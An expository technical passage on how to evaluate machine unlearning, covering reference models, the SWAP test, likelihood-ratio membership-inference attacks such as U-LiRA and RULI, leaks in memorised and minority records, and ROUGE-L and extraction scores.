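Suppose five retrained models have AUCs of 0.46, 0.47, 0.47, 0.49 and 0.51. Their mean is 0.48 and their standard deviation *s* is 0.02. An unlearned model is also a single outcome, so the tester should allow for its variation as well as for the error in the mean. For *k* retrained models the combined standard error is

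*s* √(1 + 1/*k*),

or about 0.022 here. With only five models to estimate *s* from, a 95% range is about 2.8 times that on either side, or 0.42 to 0.54. An unlearned model at 0.36 clearly differs from the retrained ones, while one at 0.44 could be one of them. (Falling inside the range doesn't prove that a model is equivalent to a retrained one, which requires a margin chosen in advance.) If the tester had trained only the model that scored 0.51, there would have been no way to tell whether 0.44 was unusual.

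*SAUL* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, indicates how large this variation is on the Harry Potter books. It reports a PrivLeak of −16.66 ± 2.90 for its own method, −30.77 ± 5.41 for a competitor called BLUR and −2.13 ± 3.89 for a method designed to resist relearning. MUSE accepts anything from −5 to +5, so the last score passes, but its spread runs from about −6 to +2, which crosses the lower limit.

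An error in the reference affects every method's score. If the average retrained AUC is 0.50 but the tester's only retrained model happens to have 0.47, an unlearned model with 0.49 gets a PrivLeak of +4.3 instead of −2.0. Repeating the unlearning runs won't reveal the mistake, because each run is compared with the same faulty reference.

### Swapping the forget and holdout sets

*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) introduces a way to cancel differences between the two sets. The method comes from cryptography, where researchers measure security by imagining a game between a defender and an attacker.

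Their *unlearning sample inference game* starts with a random split of a data set into retain, forget and holdout sets, with the last two equal in size. The defender trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. The attacker gets access to the unlearned model and to examples drawn either only from the forget set or only from the holdout set, and has to guess which.

For one split, the *signed advantage* is the rate at which the attacker guesses "forget" when the examples come from the forget set, minus the rate at which it does so when they come from the holdout set. The overall *advantage* is the absolute value of the average signed advantage over all possible splits. Tu and colleagues define *unlearning quality* as 1 minus the advantage of the best possible attacker.

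Every attacker has an advantage of exactly zero against a retrained model. The proof pairs each split with one in which the forget and holdout sets are swapped. A retrained model depends only on the retain set, which is the same in both splits, so the attacker faces the same distribution of models. Any tendency to call certain texts "forget" therefore helps the attacker in one split as much as it hurts in the other.

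Nobody can train a model for every split, so Tu and colleagues propose the *SWAP test*, which uses one split and the same split with the forget and holdout sets swapped. Suppose a tester has 100 easy texts and 100 hard ones, and the attack guesses "forget" whenever a text's loss is below a fixed limit. Each cell below gives the attack's rate of "forget" guesses on the forget texts minus its rate on the holdout texts.

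| Model | Easy texts are the forget set | Hard texts are the forget set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 | 0 |
| Under-unlearned | 0.75 − 0.40 = +0.35 | 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Over-unlearned | 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 | 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50 | −0.40 |

The advantages are 0, 0.15 and 0.40. A tester who ran only the split with hard forget texts would have seen −0.05 for the under-unlearned model and might have passed it, although its forget texts still look more familiar than they should. The test also detects over-unlearning, because both differences are then negative and don't cancel. The differences must keep their signs until after averaging. Otherwise the retrained model's +0.20 and −0.20 would average 0.20, and a perfect method would appear to leak.

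Swapping the two sets also works with an AUC. If a retrained model has an AUC of 0.89 with the hospital's 2019 letters as the forget set, it has an AUC of 0.11 with the 2025 letters as the forget set, and the average is 0.5. The correct reference for the averaged score is therefore 0.5, even when the two sets differ.

The SWAP test requires a second original model, trained on the retain set and the former holdout set, and a second unlearning run. Although it doesn't require a retrained model, it takes about as much compute as retraining. Tu and colleagues also averaged three models for each split to reduce the effect of random seeds.

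Two unrelated random splits can't replace a swapped pair. Tu and colleagues prove this with an attacker who ignores the model and has a list of the examples that were in the forget set both times or in the holdout set both times. The attacker waits for an example on the list, so it always guesses correctly and has an advantage of 1 against any method, including retraining. In a swapped pair, every example switches sets, so the list is empty.

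Swapping has limits when the forget set is not a random sample. Tu and colleagues assume that it is, and warn that their theory does not hold for other kinds of removal, such as unlearning a whole class of images. The retrained model's differences still cancel in a single swapped pair. But if the forget set is one patient's unusual records and the holdout set is ordinary ones, half of the result comes from removing ordinary records, which nobody requested.

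### Why subtraction is not always enough

A simpler correction would be to run the attack on the retrained model and subtract its score. Tu and colleagues argue against this with six examples, A to F. On a retrained model, an attack assigns them these probabilities of belonging to the forget set, and it guesses "forget" at 0.5 or above:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

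Suppose the forget set is D, E and F, and two imperfect unlearning methods leave traces that raise the probability of each of these examples, by 0.1 for the better method and 0.2 for the worse. D rises to 0.2 or 0.3, still below the threshold, and E and F were already above it. No guess changes, so the attack is right on four of the six examples against both unlearned models and the retrained model. Subtracting the retrained model's accuracy gives both methods zero, the same score a perfect method would get.

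The difference between the methods appears after the swap, when A, B and C are the forget set. The better method then pushes B over the threshold, and the worse one pushes both B and C over. Averaged over the two splits, the advantage is 0 for retraining, 1/6 for the better method and 1/3 for the worse one.

This example is a stronger argument against subtracting accuracies than against subtracting AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold. With D, E and F as the forget set and ties counting half, the AUCs are 0.56 for the retrained model, 0.61 for the better method and 0.72 for the worse one, so subtraction ranks them correctly. Subtraction can still fail when the forget and holdout sets are very different. If every forget text looks more familiar than every holdout text to the retrained model, its AUC is 1, and an unlearned model that remembers the forget set can't score higher. On the mirror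 split, the retrained model's AUC would be 0, so a trace of memory could easily raise an unlearned model's AUC above it.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tu and colleagues tried the SWAP test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The forget set was a tenth of the training data. They used several existing attacks because nobody can build the best possible attacker. They also calculated a plain AUC without swapping, which they report as 1 − AUC; the table converts it back to AUC. Fisher forgetting is a method from Golatkar and colleagues, and selective synaptic dampening weakens the parameters that matter most for the forget set.

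| Method | Unlearning quality with SWAP | Plain AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.587 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.628 | 0.70 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.709 | 0.68 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0.888 | 0.76 |
| Retraining | 0.993 | 0.51 |

Retraining scores almost exactly what the theory predicts. It also ranks first under the plain AUC, but there "no unlearning" ranks ahead of the three approximate methods, and selective synaptic dampening ranks last. With SWAP, selective synaptic dampening is the best of the approximate methods. Swapping may not explain the whole reversal, because the two columns also differ in how they turn an attack into a score.

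Unlearning quality needs its own reference score because a model with nothing removed still scores 0.587, partly because current attacks are weak, according to Tu and colleagues. A score of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that a method has removed 60% of the data's influence. Tu and colleagues also tested retraining only the network's last layer, which scored 0.576, slightly worse than leaving the model unchanged.

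### When nobody can afford to retrain

Fully retraining a large language model is usually infeasible, and so is training a second original model for the SWAP test, but testers can use several substitutes.

The most common approach is to *add the forget set by fine-tuning*, as Lee and colleagues did for MUSE. Repeating only that stage takes little enough compute that running several seeds or a SWAP test is practical. The base model also provides a rough check on the data, since an AUC far from 0.5 before any fine-tuning means that the forget and holdout sets differ. But the results apply to data that a model was trained on recently and repeatedly, and don't show how well a method removes a page that appeared once, early in pretraining, among trillions of other tokens. The comparison also fails if the base model was already trained on the forget set, because the supposedly retrained model then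 retains information from it too.

A developer could instead *retrain a smaller model*. Tu and colleagues found that the ranking of unlearning methods stayed mostly the same when they changed the size of the data set or the depth of the network, but the scores changed. Gradient ascent had an unlearning quality of 0.124 with a tenth of the data and 0.656 with all of it, and moved from last to fourth of the six approximate methods. A small experiment can therefore help a developer choose a method, but it can't supply the reference score for a larger model. Tu and colleagues tested image classifiers, and language models may behave differently.

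Another option is to *estimate the reference from unseen texts*. Yang and colleagues designed their method for auditors who have a finished model, some known training examples and only mismatched non-members. They convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its content. They learn from the non-members how the attack score depends on those numbers, then predict the scores the training examples would have had if the model had never seen them. The hospital would learn from letters of other years how date and topic affect the loss, then predict the loss on unseen letters from 2019.

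The prediction is unreliable if the training examples are unlike any of the non-members, or if the numbers leave out something that affects the score. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues group the non-members by how similar they are to the training data. They predict one group's scores from another's, check the predictions against the actual scores, and measure how fast the error grows as the groups become less similar. They then reduce their estimate of the leak accordingly. On several image and language data sets, this method gave more stable estimates than the alternatives.

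Yang and colleagues built the method to audit ordinary training, and it treats a high score as evidence of membership. To catch over-unlearning, an auditor would also have to run it with the scores reversed. The method predicts how unseen texts would score under the *unlearned* model. If unlearning has damaged that model's predictions for every text of a certain kind, seen or unseen, the forget set's scores may perfectly match those expected of unseen texts, even though a retrained model would behave quite differently.

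The most ambitious substitute is a detector that needs no reference model. In SVELA, a shared task in the EVALITA 2026 evaluation campaign, entrants received unlearned language models and had to classify information about fictional people as retained, forgotten or never used. In *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli recorded the raw scores the model gave every possible next token as it answered a question. They summarised these scores with simple statistics, such as the average and spread, and trained a classifier on labelled examples.

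Berta and Cerquitelli measured success with macro-F1, which averages a combined score for precision and completeness across the three classes. When the classifier combined several questions about one person, it scored 0.318 for a model with one billion parameters and 0.328 for one with three billion, against 0.281 and 0.286 for the official baseline. These gains were about as large as the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.037 and 0.044. On individual facts, the classifier scored 0.288 and 0.284. Random guessing would score about 0.33 if the three classes were equally common. Berta and Cerquitelli describe the absolute performance as moderate and note that the method needs access to the model's raw scores.

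Such detectors perform so close to chance that a "never used" result is very weak evidence that a removal worked. A more accurate detector would still need labelled examples of forgotten and unseen information, which an auditor examining a commercial model seldom has. If that detector could reliably tell forgotten facts from ones the model had never seen, this would show that the unlearning had left a trace.

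## Testing each removed record with a likelihood ratio

An AUC describes a whole forget set, but someone who asks a developer to remove a record wants to know about that record. The *likelihood-ratio attack* (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests one record at a time. It compares the model's score on a record with other models' scores on the same record, which accounts for some records being easier to predict than others. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) adapted the attack to unlearning as U-LiRA in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*.

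### From LiRA to U-LiRA

LiRA has four steps:

1. Train many *shadow models*, which imitate the model under attack. Each uses the same training procedure on a different random sample of similar data. Some samples include the record and others leave it out.
2. Score the record with every shadow model. If a classifier gives probability *p* to the correct answer, the score is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so higher means more like training data. For a language model, the loss can take its place.
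3. Fit a Gaussian (a bell curve) to the scores in each group, using their mean and standard deviation.
4. Score the record with the model under attack. Divide the height of the "trained" curve at that score by the height of the "never trained" curve.

A ratio above 1 favours "trained". Attackers use a ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects more true cases, provided that both curves are correct.

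LiRA's "trained" group contains only models that trained on the record and never unlearned it, so the test has no distribution of scores for unlearned records. U-LiRA replaces that group with shadow models that trained on the record and then went through the same unlearning method as the model being tested. Kurmanji and colleagues had already used a similar adaptation. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes U-LiRA as requiring both the original and the unlearned model, but Hayes and colleagues' algorithm scores the record with only one model.

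Suppose the shadow models give one record these scores, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group:

| Shadow models | Average score | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the record | 5 | 0.99 |
| Retrained without it | 2 | 0.88 |
| Unlearned | −1 | 0.27 |

The model under attack gives the record a score of −1. The height of a Gaussian at distance *d* from its centre is proportional to e^(−*d*²/2) when the standard deviation is 1. The score is 6 away from the trained models' average, 3 away from the retrained models' and exactly at the unlearned models'. The ratios are:

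- LiRA: e^(−18) / e^(−4.5) = e^(−13.5), or about 10⁻⁶
- U-LiRA: e^0 / e^(−4.5) = e^(4.5), or about 90

LiRA classifies the record as never seen with near certainty, while U-LiRA classifies it as removed with a probability of 90/91, or about 0.99, if the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand. A tester who ran only LiRA would therefore pass a badly over-unlearned record.

The verdict can still be wrong, because U-LiRA's ratio is above 1 for any score below 0.5, and about 7% of retrained models would score the record that low by chance. Matching the retrained models' average score isn't enough to defeat the attack. If the unlearned models also averaged 2 but had a standard deviation of 2, a score of 6 would be about 200 times as likely from an unlearned model as from a retrained one.

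U-LiRA uses shadow models to estimate whether unlearning raises or lowers a record's score. Over-unlearning therefore raises its accuracy above 50%, even though it lowers the AUC of a loss-based attack below 0.5. If U-LiRA does worse than chance, the likely causes are sampling error and shadow models that don't resemble the target model.

### How an average hides leaks

Suppose retrained models give every forget and holdout record a score of about 2, again with a standard deviation of 1. An unlearning method leaves half of the forget set at 8 and pushes the other half down to −4. Almost every holdout record then looks less familiar than the first half and more familiar than the second, so the AUC is 0.5. U-LiRA would still identify nearly all of the forget records, because each is six standard deviations from its average score under retraining.

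A two-sided rule on the raw scores would catch this, because 8 and −4 are both outside the normal range. But it can fail when some records are easier to predict than others:

| Records | Average score, retrained models | Average score, unlearned models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half of the forget set | 5 | −1 |
| Hard half of the forget set | −1 | 5 |

If the holdout set has the same mix of easy and hard records, half of its scores will be near 5 and half near −1. The forget set's scores under the unlearned model will be split the same way. Because the two distributions are then identical, no rule based on the score alone can beat guessing, even though every forget record has again moved six standard deviations from its own reference.

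### Image classifiers and PaLM 2

Hayes and colleagues tested whether weaker attacks miss leaks in practice. They trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so each image was in the training data of about 128 models. For each model, they drew 40 forget sets of 200 images, all from one class, and unlearned each set separately. They used half of the resulting 10,240 unlearned models as shadow models and the other half as targets.

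"Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy" compares U-LiRA with an attack from Kurmanji and colleagues that applies a single rule to all images. That attack fits a simple classifier to the target model's outputs on half of the forget images and half of a set of unseen images, then tests it on the rest. Learning from the target model gave the weaker attack an advantage over U-LiRA, which had only the shadow models to learn from.

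Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. The weaker attack's accuracy fell below 55% against the two best unlearning methods, SCRUB and a method that continues training on the retain set while pushing many parameters towards zero. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large on the same models, so if the weaker attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%. An attack that matches a stronger one on the original model may therefore still miss much of what remains after unlearning.

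Results varied by image, and every method left some forget images easier to identify than before. Unlearning also exposed retained images. With NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set, the attack did better on nearly 70% of retained images after unlearning. The extra training on those images may have made the model overfit them. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) also found that many retained records became more exposed, although it measured this on an image classifier.

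Hayes and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 general prompts and answers plus 300 examples of their own: 100 random strings, 100 exchanges that revealed private details and 100 false answers. After 15 passes, the model had memorised all 300. They then unlearned one group at a time, either by gradient ascent or by continuing to train on the retained examples, and ran the attack after each of ten passes.

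U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher for the private details and false answers. For the random strings, it dropped sharply by the second pass when Hayes and colleagues continued training on the retained examples, as the losses on the removed strings overlapped with those of models that had never seen them. Accuracy rose again from the third pass, and by the tenth it was back at its level before unlearning. The two groups of losses had separated again, but the removed strings now had higher losses than unseen ones, instead of lower.

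An ordinary AUC would have started near 1, passed through 0.5 and ended near 0. Someone choosing the lowest AUC would have picked the last checkpoint, but the second is best by U-LiRA. The unlearning method never directly raises the loss on the forget set, so over-unlearning can happen without gradient ascent.

Hayes and colleagues also tried dropping each string from further unlearning steps once its log-probability fell below the average for models that had never trained on it. The log-probabilities of many dropped strings kept falling anyway, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a high loss. U-LiRA's accuracy was still over 75% when unlearning ended.

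### Two meanings of "never trained"

The U-LiRA algorithm compares unlearned models with retrained ones. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that this comparison mixes up two questions. An outside observer has only the released model, which went through unlearning whether or not it trained on a particular record. A developer who wants to know how well unlearning imitates retraining needs to compare the released model with one that never went through unlearning.

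The RULI test calculates two likelihood ratios for each removed record. The *privacy* ratio compares models that unlearned the record with models that never trained on it but unlearned other records. The *efficacy* ratio compares models that unlearned the record with retrained models.

Suppose unlearning damages a model so badly that the record in the worked example scores about −1 whether or not the model was ever trained on it. The privacy ratio is then 1, so an observer can't use the score to infer whether the record was in the training data. The efficacy ratio is still 90, because the record would score about 2 on a retrained model. An observer who used the retrained models as a reference would conclude that the developer had removed the record, even if it had never been in the training data.

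Naderloui and colleagues found a gap of this kind on CIFAR-10. With the parameter-shrinking method, the privacy attack was right 54.4% of the time and the efficacy attack 81.1%. The unlearned models were easy to tell from retrained ones, even though an observer could learn little about which records had been removed.

It therefore helps to check which comparison a published U-LiRA score uses. For CIFAR-10, Hayes and colleagues took the "never trained" scores from models that had unlearned other images, so their results answer the observer's question. For PaLM 2, they used models fine-tuned without the extra examples, so those results show how much unlearning differed from retraining.

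### Detections at a low false-alarm rate

An attack can do little better than guessing on average and still expose some people. An attack that identifies 5% of removed patient records with certainty and guesses on the rest has an AUC of only 0.525, but the patients in that 5% have no protection.

To catch this, testers report the *true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate*. They set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags, say, 1% of never-trained records, and measure the share of removed records it flags. Blind guessing would also flag 1% of the removed records, while the attack just described would flag about 6%. On the worked example's record, U-LiRA would detect 75% of unlearned models at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 46% at 0.1%.

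*WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) used U-LiRA this way on CIFAR-10 to test a defence for unlearned models. It reports results for the whole forget set and for the 1% of images that the original model had memorised most strongly. The table shows results for four unlearning methods without the defence. SalUn changes only the parameters that matter most for the forget set, and BadTeacher trains the model to imitate an incompetent one on the forget set.

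| Method | AUC, all | AUC, most memorised | Detected at 1% false positives, all | Detected at 1% false positives, most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 0.543 | 0.710 | 4.7% | 22.7% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.545 | 0.649 | 3.0% | 15.7% |
| SalUn | 0.572 | 0.910 | 6.2% | 32.1% |
| BadTeacher | 0.725 | 0.902 | 17.7% | 29.5% |

SalUn's AUC of 0.572 suggests a modest leak, but for the most memorised images it is 0.910.

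The reliability of a flag depends on what share of the candidates are removed records. At SCRUB's rate of 4.7%, about 82% of flags are correct if half of the candidates are removed records. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates are removed records, the attack flags about 5 of them, along with about 99 records that the model never saw.

Measuring these rates also requires large samples. With 250 never-trained records, a false-positive rate of 1% is only two or three records, and a rate of 0.1% is impossible to measure. Readers can also check the rates for consistency, because detections can't fall as the permitted false-positive rate rises. For another method, *WARP* reports detection rates on the most memorised images of 8.9% at 0.1% false positives and 3.4% at 1%, which can't both be right.

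A tester using plain loss also needs to check for both unusually high and unusually low losses, because a rule that flags only low ones may miss every record in an over-unlearned forget set at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Memorised and minority records

Researchers usually choose the forget set at random, which makes these leaks easy to miss. Naderloui and colleagues ran ordinary LiRA with 256 shadow models on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and classed only 627 as highly memorised. For 16,586 others, the attack barely beat chance even before unlearning, so a random forget set contains mostly images that were never at much risk.

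They then built forget sets that mixed highly memorised images with low-risk ones and attacked only the memorised images. The table shows the privacy results for SCRUB, measured with their reimplementation of U-LiRA.

| Attack | Images attacked | Accuracy | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | Random, one class | 53.8% | 1.1% |
| RULI | Random, one class | 53.3% | 1.7% |
| U-LiRA | Highly memorised | 62.8% | 8.6% |
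| RULI | Highly memorised | 65.5% | 11.8% |

Changing the images made far more difference than changing the attack. The results also depended on which other images were in the forget set. When the set contained only memorised images, RULI's AUC against SCRUB was 0.57, but it rose to 0.74 when the set also contained low-risk images. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that each unlearning step averages over a batch of images, so the model changes too little to unlearn the memorised ones. Grouping images with similar levels of memorisation cut the attack's accuracy to 61% and its detection rate to 3%.

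On random images, RULI had an AUC of 0.45 against the parameter-shrinking method. This probably isn't a sign of over-unlearning, which should raise RULI's AUC because RULI, like U-LiRA, learns the direction of the change from its shadow models. With about 200 images in each group, the standard error is 0.03, so 0.45 is within the range of chance.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, found similar differences in text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B on Enron emails that contained phone numbers. In the full collection, Houston's area code, 713, appears 135,307 times, while Allentown's, 484, appears once. A random forget set will rarely include an email with a code like 484.

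Wei and colleagues compared three forget sets of equal size: random emails, the same emails with the area code changed to the rarest one, and real emails with the rarest codes. The altered emails differ from the originals only in the area code, so they isolate its effect. Instead of likelihood ratios, they used ordinary attacks on the whole set and reported PrivLeak. On their scale, a positive score means under-unlearning, the reverse of the MUSE convention. The table gives their Min-K% Prob results as percentages.

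| Model and method | Random emails | Same emails, rare code | Real emails with rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no unlearning | +30.0 | +44.7 | +52.4 |
| GPT-2, SCRUB | +29.5 | +45.0 | +52.7 |
| GPT-2, gradient ascent | +15.1 | +24.2 | +17.1 |
| Llama-2, no unlearning | +7.6 | +11.5 | +17.9 |
| Llama-2, gradient ascent | −62.5 | −45.9 | −51.7 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that minority records leak at least 20% more in most cases. Much of that gap exists before unlearning, because the models already remember emails with rare codes better. The GPT-2 forget sets contained only 100 emails, so the standard error of PrivLeak is about 6 points and small differences in the table mean little.

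Rare emails looked more familiar than random ones in every row, including the last, where the scores for rare codes are closer to zero but the signs show the same order. Gradient ascent pushed all three groups too far, and the random emails furthest. NegGrad+ on Llama-2 didn't follow this pattern, scoring −6.9 for random emails and −27.1 for the altered ones.

Results from the same Llama-2 models also show that a test on typical records can miss a problem with rare ones. With an attack that adjusts the loss for how well a text compresses, gradient ascent had a PrivLeak of −1.4 on random emails, which is within MUSE's five-point limit, but +8.3 on real emails with rare codes, which exceeds it. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the worst score of the three forget sets.

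### What a failed attack proves

If an attack succeeds on well-matched records, the unlearned model leaks, but if it fails, the model may still leak in a way that this attack can't detect. The weaker attack's accuracy of under 55% and U-LiRA's higher accuracy are therefore both lower limits on the leak.

A weak attack may still be good enough to compare methods. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) uses attacks that take little compute because, in the experiments by Hayes and colleagues, they usually ranked methods in the same order as U-LiRA. That is reasonable for a developer choosing between two settings, but even a reliable ranking doesn't show that the best method is safe. The order can also depend on which records are tested. In the *WARP* results, BadTeacher leaks much more than SalUn over the whole forget set but about the same amount on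 the most memorised images. SCRUB and NegGrad+ are almost tied on the whole set, but SCRUB leaks more on the memorised images.

U-LiRA can also fail when a Gaussian doesn't fit the scores. Suppose half of the unlearned models score a record above its reference and half below, with the same overall mean and standard deviation as the retrained models. The two fitted curves are then identical, so every ratio is 1. Hayes and colleagues constructed an example close to this, in which U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time. Replacing the Gaussian with a *kernel density estimate*, which draws a smooth curve through the scores without assuming a shape, raised accuracy to nearly 80%. For one real CIFAR-10 image with skewed scores, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%.

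These examples don't show how well Gaussians fit scores from language models, and the fit may be poor for two reasons. A loss can't fall below zero, so the losses on a strongly memorised text may cluster near zero. Gradient ascent may also raise the loss on a text by very different amounts in different runs, which would give the scores a long tail. Naderloui and colleagues used kernel density estimates throughout, including in tests of unlearning seven-token sequences from two small language models. RULI detected up to 54% of those sequences at a false-positive rate of 1%. To choose between Gaussians and kernel density estimates, a tester can hold back some shadow models and check which method classifies them better.

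Neither curve is reliable with very few shadow models. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports U-LiRA accuracies from 67.7% to 98.3% for different methods, using three unlearned and three retrained shadow models. With three scores, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the estimate. With ten, the number used in each group for PaLM 2, the range is about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, and with 128 it is about 0.9 to 1.1.

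### The cost, and the limits on large language models

Gu, He and Chen say in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) that LiRA takes about 4.8 GPU-hours for each CIFAR-10 record. Testers can reduce the time per record by using the same shadow models for many records, as Hayes and colleagues did. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026), which calls U-LiRA the strongest test of its kind, still needed 1,280 unlearned models for its CIFAR-10 test. For PaLM 2, Hayes and colleagues give a total of 2,400 models, but the runs they describe add up to 160: 20 without the extra examples, 20 with them and 120 unlearned. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that, for 1,200 target images, RULI takes 36 times as much computation as training one shadow model, and U-LiRA takes 270 times as much.

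Gu and colleagues' faster attack, A-LiRA, trains only two shadow models, one with the image and one without. It estimates the spread of scores from flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the image. This approach cuts the time by 88%. But scoring copies with a single model doesn't measure how much retrained models differ from seed to seed, and text has no obvious equivalent of rotating a picture. Like ordinary LiRA, A-LiRA also compares "trained" with "never trained", so it could mistake an over-unlearned record for one the model was never trained on.

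Pretraining even one large language model is too expensive for most testers. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary LiRA on smaller models, pretraining more than 4,000 of them on web text, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters each. When each model was trained for one pass over an amount of text suited to its size, and each attack used 128 shadow models, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Doubling the shadow models to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%, so a shortage of shadow models doesn't explain the low scores.

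The attack worked better when models trained on the same data repeatedly. Against a model with 44 million parameters, its AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the training data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. Against a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes. Many verdicts on individual texts could change with a different random seed.

Even a strong attack may therefore score only slightly above chance before unlearning on a page that the model saw only once in pretraining, so a fall to 0.5 is weak evidence of removal. Unlearning could even make such a page easier to identify if gradient ascent gives the barely remembered text an abnormally high loss, a signal that the original training did not create.

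## Reading extraction rates and quiz scores that fall below the reference

Attack scores measure how familiar a text is to a model, but publishers and safety teams are more concerned with what the model can produce, which extraction rates and quiz scores measure. A model that was never trained on the forget set rarely scores zero on either of these, yet benchmarks usually treat a lower score as better.

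### Counting shared words with ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L is a common extraction score. In MUSE, Lee and colleagues use it to measure verbatim memory, by comparing the model's continuations of forget texts with the real ones, and knowledge, by comparing its answers to questions about those texts with the correct ones.

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the number of words in the model's output gives the precision, and dividing it by the number of words in the real text gives the recall. The score combines the two:

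F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. The correct answer to one question is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in Historical Fiction", and a model answered "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy". Five words match in order, so precision is 5/9, recall is 5/7 and F1 is 0.63 (the paper prints 0.8). The score is high even though the model got the only fact in the answer wrong.

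Dorna and colleagues measured how often this kind of overlap misleads. They trained 30 models on the facts in a TOFU forget set, presented in various formats, and another 30 on similar data without those facts. When they compared a random model from each group, the one trained on the facts had the higher ROUGE score only about 79% of the time.

### What a model gets right without seeing the text

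On MUSE's news articles, the retrained model scores 20.8 out of 100 for verbatim memory and 33.1 for knowledge, although it never saw the forget set. Any two news articles share words such as "the" and "said", and the opening of an article supplies names and a topic that the rest will probably repeat.

A model can also guess part of an answer. One MUSE question is about the position to which the MP Stuart McDonald has been appointed, and the answer is "The SNP's new treasurer". A model that had learned only McDonald's party might answer "The SNP's new spokesman" and score 0.75. Articles in the retain set may also report some of the same events.

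The table lists ROUGE scores and attack AUCs for several of the news models. The AUCs are scaled so that higher means more like training data.

| Model | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
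| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 0.02 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 0.03 |
| NPO with penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | 0.98 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 0.01 |

A verbatim score of zero means that the model's continuations share almost no words with the real ones. Ordinary English on any subject would share a few, so these two models no longer produce ordinary English.

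In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of collapse in another language model trained on BBC articles. After gradient ascent, the model repeated itself almost continuously. Only 0.8% of the tokens in its output were distinct, compared with 28% for a model that had not been trained on the articles.

Lee and colleagues want unlearned models to match the retrained one, but they mark both memory scores as better when lower and describe methods that score below the retrained model as performing exceptionally well. ROUGE-L therefore penalises over-unlearning only if the tester compares the unlearned model's score with the reference score.

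A close match on one score doesn't rule out a problem on another. NPO with retain-set training reproduces almost none of the text, but its knowledge score is far above the retrained model's. Who's Harry Potter nearly matches the retrained model's verbatim score, but an attacker who reverses the usual rule can pick out almost every forget text. Small differences in the knowledge score also mean little, because the test has only 100 questions and its standard error could be almost 5 points. The score of 31.0 for gradient ascent with retain-set training is therefore indistinguishable from the reference of 33.1.

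*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) counts a memory score as a success if it is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the retrained model's and the unlearned model remains useful. It treats anything below that range as severe over-unlearning. For verbatim memory of the news, the accepted range is 6.2 to 31.2, so the scores of 0, 1.2 and 4.9 in the table all fail.

This rule catches collapsed models, but it is too loose to test for privacy. NPO with the penalty passes on both memory scores and on usefulness, yet its attack AUC is 0.98.

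Liu and colleagues instead report the average gap between a model and the reference model on four measures of text similarity. A score ten points below the reference counts the same as one ten points above it. On the BBC articles, the gap was 71.2 for the original model, 12.4 after gradient ascent and 1.5 for their own method.

### Extraction Strength

*Extraction Strength*, another of the measures that Dorna and colleagues include, depends on how much of a text the tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If a text has *n* tokens and the model needs the first *k*, the score is

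1 − *k*/*n*.

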